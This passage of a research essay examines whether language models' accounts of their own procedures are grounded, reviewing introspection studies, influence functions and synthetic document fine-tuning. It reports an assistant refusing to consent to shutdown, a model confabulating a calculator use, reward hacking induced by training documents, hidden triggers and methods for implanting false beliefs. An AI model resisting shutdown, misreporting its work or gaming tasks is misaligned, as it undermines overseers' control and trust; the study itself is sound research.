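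Nisbett and Wilson then described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked how likely each pair was to affect each answer. These observers' guesses resembled the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. Since the observers made their guesses without access to the students' minds, the students could have produced their reports without introspection too. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with the people around them.

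Such theories are often right, as another experiment in the same article shows. Nisbett and Bellows had women read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor. They varied five facts between versions of the file, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, to measure how each fact changed readers' judgments. The readers then said how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who had not read the file guessed how much such facts would influence their own judgments. The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

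| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with real effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were almost exactly right about what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence. Without the observers, this would have looked like successful introspection. But the observers' guesses about what influenced that view had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, because it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than observers' guesses from a general description.

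The standard is sounder than the data behind it. Each correlation covers only five facts, so a gap such as 0.94 versus 0.98 means nothing. The comparison also uses averages. If the spilled coffee put one reader off and endeared the applicant to another, both could have reported this correctly and the average would hide it. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions of what would have an effect were no better than their subjects' reports. There was little follow-up work to settle these doubts. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the article as perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but knew of no experimental programme continuing it.

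Ericsson and Simon accept that Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did no better than observers, but attribute this to the experimenters' asking about causes the subjects had never attended to, so the subjects could only infer them. On this view, people do much better when reporting information they attended to, and worse with processes that practice has made automatic, because these leave few intermediate steps to report.

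An answer produced in a single forward pass looks more like the automatic kind. The reportable part of a model's activations may be its closest equivalent to attended information. If this analogy holds, a model might be able to report the intermediate results that appear there but not how it reached them. Nobody has shown that the analogy holds, but it gives a reason to score those two parts of a report separately.

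### The same model before it learned the task

For a model, the outsider can also be the same model before it learned the task. An experiment reported in February 2026 shows why this comparison matters. Researchers fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, to do four tasks without writing out any reasoning, then asked them to state the rules and justify their answers.

The easiest task was to sort a list of four to eight numbers into ascending order. In the second task, the prompt contained a table that assigned numbers to Greek letters and another that assigned colours to numbers. Given two letters, the model had to look up their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and name the colour for the result. If alpha was 9 and beta was 4, for example, the answer was the colour for 5. The model had to find the rule itself because the instructions never mentioned subtraction,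 and it couldn't memorise the answers because both tables changed every time.

The third task was a board game the researchers had invented, played on a four-by-four grid with one piece per player. A piece could capture the other only from a "hot" square, and the hot squares formed a chequerboard pattern. The last task was to find the first move in chess puzzles.

Both models improved at all four tasks, but their explanations of chess and the board game did not improve with their play. They justified their moves with rules they had made up. They could explain the sorting rule, but not reliably, and sometimes claimed to have put the numbers in alphabetical order. The researchers conclude that the models were generally unable to put into words how they did the tasks.

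In another version of the table task, the model had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them, and after training it often stated this rule correctly. The researchers first took this for an exception, but then noticed that the model had named addition about as often before any training, so training had barely improved the accuracy of its reports. Adding is the obvious thing to do with two numbers, so the model could guess the rule without having learned to follow it.

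Such an experiment should therefore use a rule that an untrained model seldom guesses, and measure how much the rate of correct reports rises from its starting level. Sorting is almost as unsuitable as addition because it is too easy to guess. The comparison is harder to make for ordinary arithmetic, because models learn it during pretraining and few developers publish versions from early enough in pretraining.

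The failures are less conclusive than the false success because fine-tuning had damaged the models' ability to explain anything. After long training on chess, they tended to answer questions about the game with a move, even though the researchers had mixed in general question-and-answer examples to prevent this. The models' new skills were also narrow. A model that had learned to sort was noticeably worse at inserting a number into a sorted list. A skill confined to one kind of prompt may have little connection with whatever produces explanations, and a larger model that learned the same skill more broadly might describe it better.

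Letting the models write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. The researchers trained both on the board game again, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers without specifying how the model should reach them. Both models learned to play without learning to state the rules correctly. GPT-OSS-20B still responded that it did not know them.

### Asking about oneself and about AI in general

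*Strangers to Themselves* uses a wider range of outsiders. It covers nine tests of behaviour and nine models from six developers. Three of the models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were tested both with and without written reasoning. In the test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a model answers questions in many academic subjects and the user then disputes its correct answers. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned its correct answers in each subject and asked it to predict those rates. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so it scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often.

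The table gives the scores averaged over models and tests. In one column the models saw only an outline of the situation, and in the other they saw the exact questions or scenarios from the test.

| Source of the prediction | Outline only | Exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself, averaged | 0.10 | 0.35 |

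The extra information helps models just as much when the question is about AI agents in general as when it is about themselves, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that models know themselves moderately well once they have enough information. The pattern was similar when the researchers showed each model a record of its own behaviour under other conditions. That raised its score to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 when it read the same record as an outside analyst.

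The 0.35 for the other models' answers somewhat exaggerates the outsiders' advantage, because averaging several predictions cancels some of the noise in each. It is fairer to compare one model's predictions at a time with the behaviour of every model. These predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others. If they contained much real self-knowledge, the first figure should be clearly higher than the second.

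A model asked about AI agents in general might imagine what it would do itself and report that. To make this less likely, the researchers removed the word "you" from the descriptions. Whether the final question was about the model itself or a typical AI assistant then made practically no difference. A model could still consult itself without the word "you", and one result hints that this happens. When models predicted how another named model would do on particular exam questions, their predictions fitted their own results (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). Reading a question may lead a model to start answering it, even when the prediction is about another model.

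That result comes from the data the researchers used to develop their methods. A related result from the same data did not hold up. Models' predictions of exam accuracy fitted their own results better than other models' results by 0.17, but this advantage shrank to 0.03 in the data held back for the final test.

Asking a model about itself does make the answer more flattering. From an outline, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general. Part of the reason is that models tend to answer "would you?" with a statement of policy. In a comparison of wordings on the smaller models, 72 percent of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of answers about a typical AI agent.

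### How much there is to know

A model can't outdo outsiders where all models behave alike, so *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is its own:

1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub> / *c*)²

Here *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling, *c*, is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given that the measured rates are imprecise. Dividing *r*<sub>pool</sub> by *c* corrects for this imprecision, and squaring the result gives the share of the reliable variation that the model has in common with the others. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the share specific to the model. For instance, if *r*<sub>pool</sub> were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9, the common share would be about 0.44 and the specific share about 0.56.

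The estimates differ widely between tests. The specific share is only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models find the same subjects difficult, and about 0.10 for the exam with misleading points. It is 0.62 for using forbidden tools under pressure, 0.76 for demographic bias in decisions such as whether to grant a loan, and about 0.97 for breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists.

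Failing to beat outsiders at predicting exam accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a model's self-knowledge. The result for demographic bias is stronger evidence, because about three quarters of the reliable variation in bias was specific to the model. Models that saw the exact test items scored 0.26 both when predicting their own bias and when predicting the bias of AI agents in general.

The airline test should be the most informative, but its final data covered only seven conditions, too few to trust either the 0.97 or the scores. The formula also gives only an upper limit, because some of what is specific to a model may be a stable quirk that the model doesn't represent in a form it could report. The estimate also depends on which other models are in the comparison, since adding a close relative of the model would make its behaviour look less distinctive.

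### From behaviour to procedures

*Strangers to Themselves* is about how often models do things, while the dispute over 36+59 is about how a model does one thing, so we can't infer from the paper's scores how often a model's account of its arithmetic would be right. There is some reason to expect a different result for arithmetic. The researchers point out that no single forward pass contains the rate at which a model gives way to users, which may be why fine-tuning models on their own record brought only narrow gains. But the rough total for 36+59 is in the activations of the pass that produces 95, so a model that could read its own activations could find it.

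The same method of comparison still works for procedures. A researcher can ask a model how it added two numbers, then ask it how a typical language model would do so and how a person would. Other models can answer the same questions. The researcher then has to score each account step by step against the traced computation, because the formula for the specific share is meant for rates and doesn't apply directly to procedures.

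Addition is a promising test case because models such as Llama 3 and Gemma-7B do it differently. If both models' reports described starting with the ones column and carrying to the left, they would match each other and what most people would guess, but not the order in which either model produces its digits. The reports would count in favour of self-knowledge if each matched its own model's trace better than the other's, and outsiders with the same information could not match that trace as well.

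## How training text becomes a claim about oneself

Some of a model's self-reports include details that are often true of people but can't be true of the model. Such details can't come from the model's computation, so they probably come from text about people.

### Details that fit only a person

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps. It claimed to have jotted down phrases such as "gentle giants", pictured a family of elephants on the savanna and chosen a simple rhyme scheme. It also claimed to have finished by reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the rhythm until it felt right.

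Gemini can't read aloud, and this version wrote no drafts before answering, so it had nothing to revise. Other steps it described are harder to dismiss. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could loosely describe activations that represent those characteristics. The rhymes in the first lines also influenced the later ones, because the model generates each word from the text so far. Comsa and Shanahan still don't count the report as introspection. They require an introspective report to accurately describe a state or process that helped cause it, and they find it far more plausible that the model was imitating how people talk about writing.

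They infer this without having traced how Gemini wrote the poem. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and changing them changed how the line ended. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. A model's claim that it chose its rhyme first could therefore be true, even if the model learned to make that claim from a guide to writing verse.

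Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it used a calculator to find the cosine of 23423 also suggests a human source, since worked solutions for students often call for a calculator at that step. Lindsey and colleagues call the reply "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true. The model may still have used a method it didn't mention. A model could improve its guess by favouring values near 1 and −1, where the cosines of random angles cluster. About 29 percent of them are above 0.9 or below −0.9, compared with 10 percent if they were evenly spread.

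Developers could train a model never to mention calculators or reading aloud. Its reports would then contain fewer obvious falsehoods but would be no better grounded. "I carried the 1" is not obviously false, because a computer program can carry. Even the claim to have used a calculator may be true for the many current assistants that can run code.

Comsa and Shanahan chose temperature for their other case because people have no such setting, so a model can't copy a person's report of it. No training document contains the right answer either, because whoever runs the model chooses the temperature for each conversation. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body heat. It did better when it first had to write a sentence about elephants and then estimate its temperature from that sentence. At a low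 temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At a high one, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Comsa and Shanahan present these as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

The account of writing the poem could come almost entirely from training text, but the temperature reports also depended on the sentence the model had just written.

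### Counting phrases

Tracing a phrase to its source text requires access to the training data, which few developers provide. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) investigates where models learn to deny being conscious, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The table shows how often three phrases occur per billion tokens in the models' training data. The Pile is Pythia's pretraining text, and Dolma is a close substitute for OLMo 2's.

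| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | OLMo 2's fine-tuning dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 |

OLMo 2 didn't learn the denial from the web, although Šekrst had expected it to because Dolma includes conversations with chatbots. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.001 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue raised this to 0.25.

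The finished model didn't describe itself consistently. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 cases, with birdsong and walks by a river. Leaving out the chat markers that show whose turn it is cut the share of replies in which it spoke as an AI from 33.8 to 5.2 percent. The format of a question can therefore determine whether a model talks like a person or like an AI assistant, so researchers who ask a model how it adds should vary the format as well as the wording.

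Counting has limits, because a common phrase doesn't necessarily cause what a model says. Šekrst also compared sentences such as "I feel anxious today" with matching sentences about others. Fine-tuning made the first-person versions relatively less probable, and on average they were also relatively less common in the fine-tuning data. But across seven items, the correlation between the two changes was −0.38, whereas a simple frequency explanation predicts a positive correlation. Seven items are too few to settle it. Counting also misses paraphrases, and a search for "I carried the 1" would find a huge number of arithmetic lessons without showing which ones mattered.

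### Estimating what one document contributed

The direct way to measure a document's contribution is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from the model that already exists. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the technique practical for models with up to 52 billion weights. The influence of a document *z* is:

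*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *θ* is the model's weights, and *f* is whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular reply. *L* is the loss, which is low when the model predicts the document well. ∇ denotes a gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each weight increases. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each weight.

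Suppose a model had only one weight. As the weight increases, the document's loss changes at a rate of −2 and the reply's log-probability at a rate of 3. The curvature is 4, so the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Because this is positive, counting the document more heavily in training would make the reply more probable. If the other documents constrained the weight ten times as strongly, the curvature would be 40 and the influence would be 0.15.

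In a model with 7 billion weights, *H* has 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues treat the layers as independent and consider only the MLPs, which leaves out anything the model learned in its attention layers. They also warn that influence functions describe small changes around the finished weights and probably miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. The two addition paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be such a circuit, in which case the method would be a poor guide to how the model learned to add, though it might still identify the sources of the model's explanation of how it adds.

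Researchers disagree about how well the estimates work. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they did poorly in most of the settings they tested, partly because a change in a model's weights does not necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had more success. When they removed influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained the model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

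Retraining is the right test, but this experiment covered only fine-tuning, and pretraining involves far more text. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they favour. Researchers should therefore choose their methods before they see the rankings.

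### What models learn from worked solutions

Ruis and colleagues wanted to know whether models solve simple mathematics problems by retrieving answers from their training text or by applying a procedure they learned from it. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they ranked a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, by their influence on the model's replies to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

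The researchers found the answers to 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger model's among the 500 most influential documents. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because documents outside the top 500 contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems.

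Influential documents for the reasoning questions tended to explain or demonstrate a method. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas the models mostly relied on different documents for each factual question. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern.

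Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures. They acknowledge that their sample was a small part of the training data, so it could have missed rare documents that mattered more. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

The study doesn't separate doing a task from describing it, because the replies contained both the working and the answer. For (7 − 4) × 7, the smaller model wrote that it would first evaluate the expression in parentheses, got 3, and then multiplied by 7. A document could have influenced this reply by making the numbers or the words around them more probable. Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the similarity between questions to the procedure, but some of it to the format of the steps. Their results are good evidence that models learn to write worked solutions from worked solutions, but much weaker evidence about how a model gets from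 36+59 to 95 in a single forward pass.

### Tracing a self-report

Nobody appears to have published an influence analysis of a model's account of how it did a task. The closest work is by Grosse and colleagues, who studied three replies from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. Two of the replies were about the assistant's own wishes or goals. In one of those two, the assistant refused a user's request to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning.

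In the 52-billion-weight model, the passage that most influenced this reply came from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The next was a story about a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert. In a much smaller model, the top passages, such as a news article about whether a government had the right "to continue existing", only shared words with the reply. The researchers found no near-copies of the reply and concluded that the larger model was imitating its training text at an abstract level.

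In Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?*, Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson similarly says that a later model, Claude 4, associates its assistant character with robots, science fiction films and news articles about chatbots. The influence analysis covered only pretraining text, although the assistant that wrote the replies had also been fine-tuned. Šekrst's counts suggest that this omission is a serious gap for statements about being an AI.

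A researcher could apply the same method to 36+59, ranking documents first by their influence on the answer, 95, and then by their influence on the explanation. If the explanation is drawn from schoolbooks, arithmetic lessons should rank much higher for the explanation than for the answer. The researcher could also rank documents for the same explanation in the third person, as in "she carried the 1". Similar rankings for both versions would suggest that the model describes itself using what it learned about other people.

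The order of phrases matters in such a search. Grosse and colleagues found that a text had much less influence if it mentioned things in the opposite order from the reply. A text that names George Washington before mentioning the first presidency does little to help a model complete "The first President of the United States was". Lessons that state a sum before explaining it are therefore the most likely to matter.

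Even a strong influence from schoolbooks wouldn't prove that the report is ungrounded. People learn the word "headache" from others, but they can still report a headache correctly because having one makes them say so. Šekrst makes the same point about how people talk about feelings in general. Influence functions can show where a model learned the words for a report, but not whether an internal state determines when it uses them.

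### Models that have read too little or too much

Researchers can also narrow down the source of a report by studying a model that never saw some of the possible sources. Šekrst generated 42,500 continuations with a Pythia model trained on the Pile, a dataset that dates from before conversations with chatbots were common online. Only 62 contained a speaker who claimed to be an AI, and on inspection all of those were accidental.

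*Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes a more extreme case. It covers talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. If that text is clean, it contains nothing about language models, but it may well include a great deal of school arithmetic. If talkie explained a sum by carrying, the explanation could not have come from text about AI. An account of a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit would be more interesting, since research papers on language models could not be its source. People estimated sums before 1931 too, so a researcher would still have to compare the account with a trace.

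The chat version of talkie is less suitable. Its developers first fine-tuned it on material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies, and fine-tuned it again on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that feedback from modern AI makes its behaviour anachronistic, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after this training. It would be better to question the version without fine-tuning by giving it a text to continue. Even that version's training data may accidentally include some later text, a problem the developers describe as a major challenge.

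Claude 3.5 Haiku came out five months before Lindsey and colleagues published their account of its two paths, so it can't have been trained on that account. Later models may have been trained on it, and on articles like the one in Scientific American, which mentions that Claude gives a textbook explanation of its arithmetic that doesn't match its inner workings. If such a model says that it combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, the description may be accurate but repeated from its training text.

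A model that recites its training text should give the published account of addition even if it adds in another way. Researchers can look for models whose traced method differs from the well-known one and check which method the models describe. They can also trace a method that nobody has described before and question the model about it before publishing the result.

### From descriptions to behaviour

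Recitation is the simplest way for training text to affect what a model says about itself. Models can also use facts or patterns from training that the current prompt doesn't state, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied this by fine-tuning models on descriptions of fictional chatbots. One description was of a chatbot called Pangolin that answers in German. When a prompt later addressed the model as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the prompt didn't mention German and the training had included no examples of Pangolin answering in it.

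A model can thus come to behave as a chatbot is described if it takes on that chatbot's role. Synthetic document fine-tuning relies on the same ability. It trains a model on many machine-written documents that assume a chosen claim is true.

Training text can also change a model's behaviour without describing that behaviour. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports training models on the immediate reactions of someone who believes they are incapable. When asked factual questions they could answer, these models said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. "I don't know" is a self-report, and the training made it less accurate even though the text contained no information about what the models knew.

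### From examples to descriptions

Out-of-context reasoning also works in the other direction, from examples to a description. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) trained models on examples of a pattern and then asked them to describe it. In one task, a model fine-tuned on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Models trained on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function relating them and compute its inverse.

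In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues applied this idea to the model's own behaviour. They trained models to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option in many scenarios, without labelling either option. Models that had learned to take risks could then describe themselves as risky. These descriptions are closer to grounded reports than the explanation of 36+59, because the training data contained only choices, with no descriptions of the model for it to repeat.

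Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found something similar with an arbitrary habit. They used 500 questions to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, to give replies with randomly assigned first or second words. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which had not appeared in its training. But it could answer only with one of the 50 assigned words, and it may simply have learned to produce a particular word whenever it saw a particular question. Asking it to predict another model's first word would help to test this. If it gave the same word as it did for itself, the original result would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

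None of these tasks required a model to describe its internal steps. A model that correctly defines a function as 3*x* + 2 has identified which output belongs to each input. It could compute that output by multiplying and adding, by combining rough and exact estimates, or by some other method. Similarly, "I added the numbers" is a true description of solving 36+59, but it omits how the model added them, which is the point in dispute.

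### When learning amounts to one added vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what changes inside a model when it learns such things. They repeated several of the tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model, and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Adding these weights to a single layer was enough for the model to describe itself as risky or safe.

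The researchers then measured what the added weights contributed to the model's activations. They compared 20 tokens from a training example with 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 contributions lay along the same line, so the training had mostly taught the model to shift its activations in one direction, called a steering vector, whatever the text was about. When the researchers trained a single vector instead of using LoRA, it worked at least as well for describing risky or safe behaviour, identifying a city and defining a function.

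Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them for many purposes, so training only has to find a vector that activates the right concept. Some of the vectors support this. The ten words that a vector for safe behaviour promoted most included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", but also "clarinet".

One exception was a task in which the model had to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned this almost perfectly with either LoRA or a vector, but could not reliably report that it had a trigger. The vectors for cities and functions were also hard to interpret. Training from different random starting points produced noticeably different vectors for the same function, and none resembled the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the function's real name and its codename.

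If this explanation is right, one vector can make a model choose the gamble and also make it more likely to call itself risky, without the model observing its own choices. Removing the vector should change both the choices and the self-description, which would make the self-description look like a grounded report. But if something else made the model choose safely while the vector stayed in place, the model might still call itself risky.

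A common cause of this kind is less likely to make reports about procedures accurate. A vector can activate "risk" because the model has a concept with that name. The model probably has no such concept for combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, unless its training text described that method. The nearest concept is ordinary addition, which is associated with the schoolbook explanation.

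The function task may also help explain why models often can't state rules they have learned. Wang, Engels and colleagues added the vector for a function only where its codename appeared, and any question about the function included that name. The subtraction rule in the February 2026 experiment with tables of Greek letters and colours had no name, so a question about it may have failed to activate what the model had learned. If so, giving the rule a codename during training should help models state it, though a model that answered "subtract the smaller number from the larger" would still not be explaining how it subtracts.

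## Rewriting the procedure in the training text

Researchers could directly test whether a model's claim to have carried the 1 comes from its training text by rewriting that text, training a model on the new version, and asking again. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, for addition or for any other procedure. But researchers have changed what models say about baking and physics by training them on rewritten text, and have changed how models behave by training them on text that describes them. Those results suggest how to design the missing experiment and what it might show.

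### Implanting a claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning is the practical substitute for retraining a model from scratch. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They start with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. In one such world, bakers preheat the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F and put frozen butter in the batter. From this description, the researchers derive a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, plans individual documents of each type, then writes and revises them. The researchers then train the target model on these documents, usually about 40,000, as if they were more pretraining text.

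*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used 11 key facts and 75 document types for each, which gave 825 combinations to plan documents from. Each plan then led to between one and ten documents.

For addition, the universe context might describe a world where schools teach children to estimate the total and then correct its last digit. The documents could include lesson plans, exam reports and forum posts by parents who can't follow their children's homework, but they would have to agree with each other. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the implanted beliefs, but in June 2025 they traced much of the improvement to a bug. The model writing the first drafts had not been given the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. A lesson plan on estimating that included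 the instruction "now carry the 1" would weaken the implanted belief in the same way.

Variety also matters, though how much depends on the test. On their strictest measure, Wang and colleagues got similar results from a million tokens of documents and a million tokens of paraphrases of the universe context. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that variety helped a lot in getting models to apply a claim in tasks unlike the training documents. A question about the model's own method is unlike a training document such as a lesson plan, so an experiment on self-reports probably needs varied documents.

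Slocum and colleagues also begin each document with a tag that they don't train the model to predict, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. That would be a serious problem here, because a model that talks about estimating in every conversation will also talk about it when someone asks about its arithmetic.

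### Measuring the belief

Wang and colleagues use "belief" to mean roughly that a model behaves consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts. They measure it in four ways. The addition examples in the table are invented.

| Measure | What the model has to do | Possible version for addition |
|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | Answer a multiple-choice question about the implanted claim | Pick what pupils work out first from four options |
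| MCQ Distinguish | Choose between the true claim and the implanted one | Say whether schools teach carrying or estimating |
| Open-Ended Belief | Answer an open question, which another model grades | Explain how a teacher would present 36+59 |
| Generative Distinguish | Read descriptions of both worlds and reason about which is real | Compare the two curricula and say which one exists |

The measures can give conflicting results. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but identified it as false when shown both laws side by side. Generative Distinguish is the strictest measure, and scores on it fell steadily as the implanted claims became less plausible.

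High scores on these measures don't necessarily mean that the model has changed much. Wang and colleagues also put the false universe context in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, without any training. For plausible claims, this worked as well as fine-tuning or better. A model can therefore score well by answering consistently with the context in its prompt.

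None of the four measures involves asking the model about itself. In an experiment on self-reports, they would show whether the training had worked. Suppose a model trained on the new documents still says that it carried the 1. If it also says that schools teach carrying, the training has failed and the experiment hasn't tested where the self-report comes from. If it says that schools teach estimating, the result is much more interesting, because the model has learned the new human procedure without applying it to itself.

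### How deep the beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues call a model's belief deep if, beyond producing the right answers, it affects related tasks, survives scrutiny, and resembles genuine knowledge inside the model. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, ranging from invented events set after the model's training data ended to a cubic law of gravity.

Fine-tuning on documents often passed these tests where the alternatives failed. Llama models with an implanted belief about baking at 450°F used that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Telling the models that they had just learned something false, and should reason from first principles, lowered belief only slightly. Many of the models also kept the belief through four turns of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, while models that had only read the claim in a system prompt often gave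 it up. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference.

The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, which were fragile under scrutiny. To look for traces inside the model, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell them apart. They tested each probe on a claim it had not seen. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed all the invented events set after the training data ended and three of the five set before. However, a probe can rely on clues unrelated to disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that one of their probes relied on this difference.

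The claim that schools teach estimating, not carrying, is fragile because the pretraining text must contradict it many times. It would be much easier to implant the claim that a particular new AI model adds by estimating, since hardly any text contradicts it and it may even be true. But implanting that claim would test whether models apply text about AI to themselves, not whether they retell human methods. To test the latter, it would be better to choose a task that people seldom write about, such as looking up numbers in two tables and combining them, and to invent a tradition of teaching it.

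### Denials may not work

A model trained on text that mentions a claim and denies it may learn the claim but not the denial. A May 2026 paper named this problem negation neglect. It could arise if the new documents mention the old method and deny it, for instance by stating that schools have stopped teaching children to carry.

After that paper appeared, the LessWrong user gabeorosan fine-tuned models on false documents with several kinds of warning. Stating flatly that the document was false had little effect on whether the models believed it. Attributing it to a known author of fiction, or having a credible expert call it false, weakened the belief significantly. gabeorosan guesses that models handle these framings better because they resemble text from earlier training. These are one person's informal experiments, but the precaution they suggest has no downside. Documents about estimating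 should describe estimating without mentioning carrying digits.

Negation neglect might also affect later models trained on text about the 36+59 example. An article explaining that Claude said it had carried the 1 when it hadn't still contains an AI model's claim to have carried the 1.

### When the text describes a model

The earlier examples implanted claims about the world, but Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, implanted claims about Claude. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of documents described Claude as often doing this, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour, and both used words related to reward hacking about equally often. The researchers trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks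 that gave them an incentive to cheat.

The Haiku model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent after the first set and fell to 2.9 percent after the second. Most, but not all, of the models the researchers tested moved in the expected directions. The effects were largest when the training that followed was very simple. More realistic training, of the kind that turns a model into an assistant, weakened the effects and sometimes removed them.

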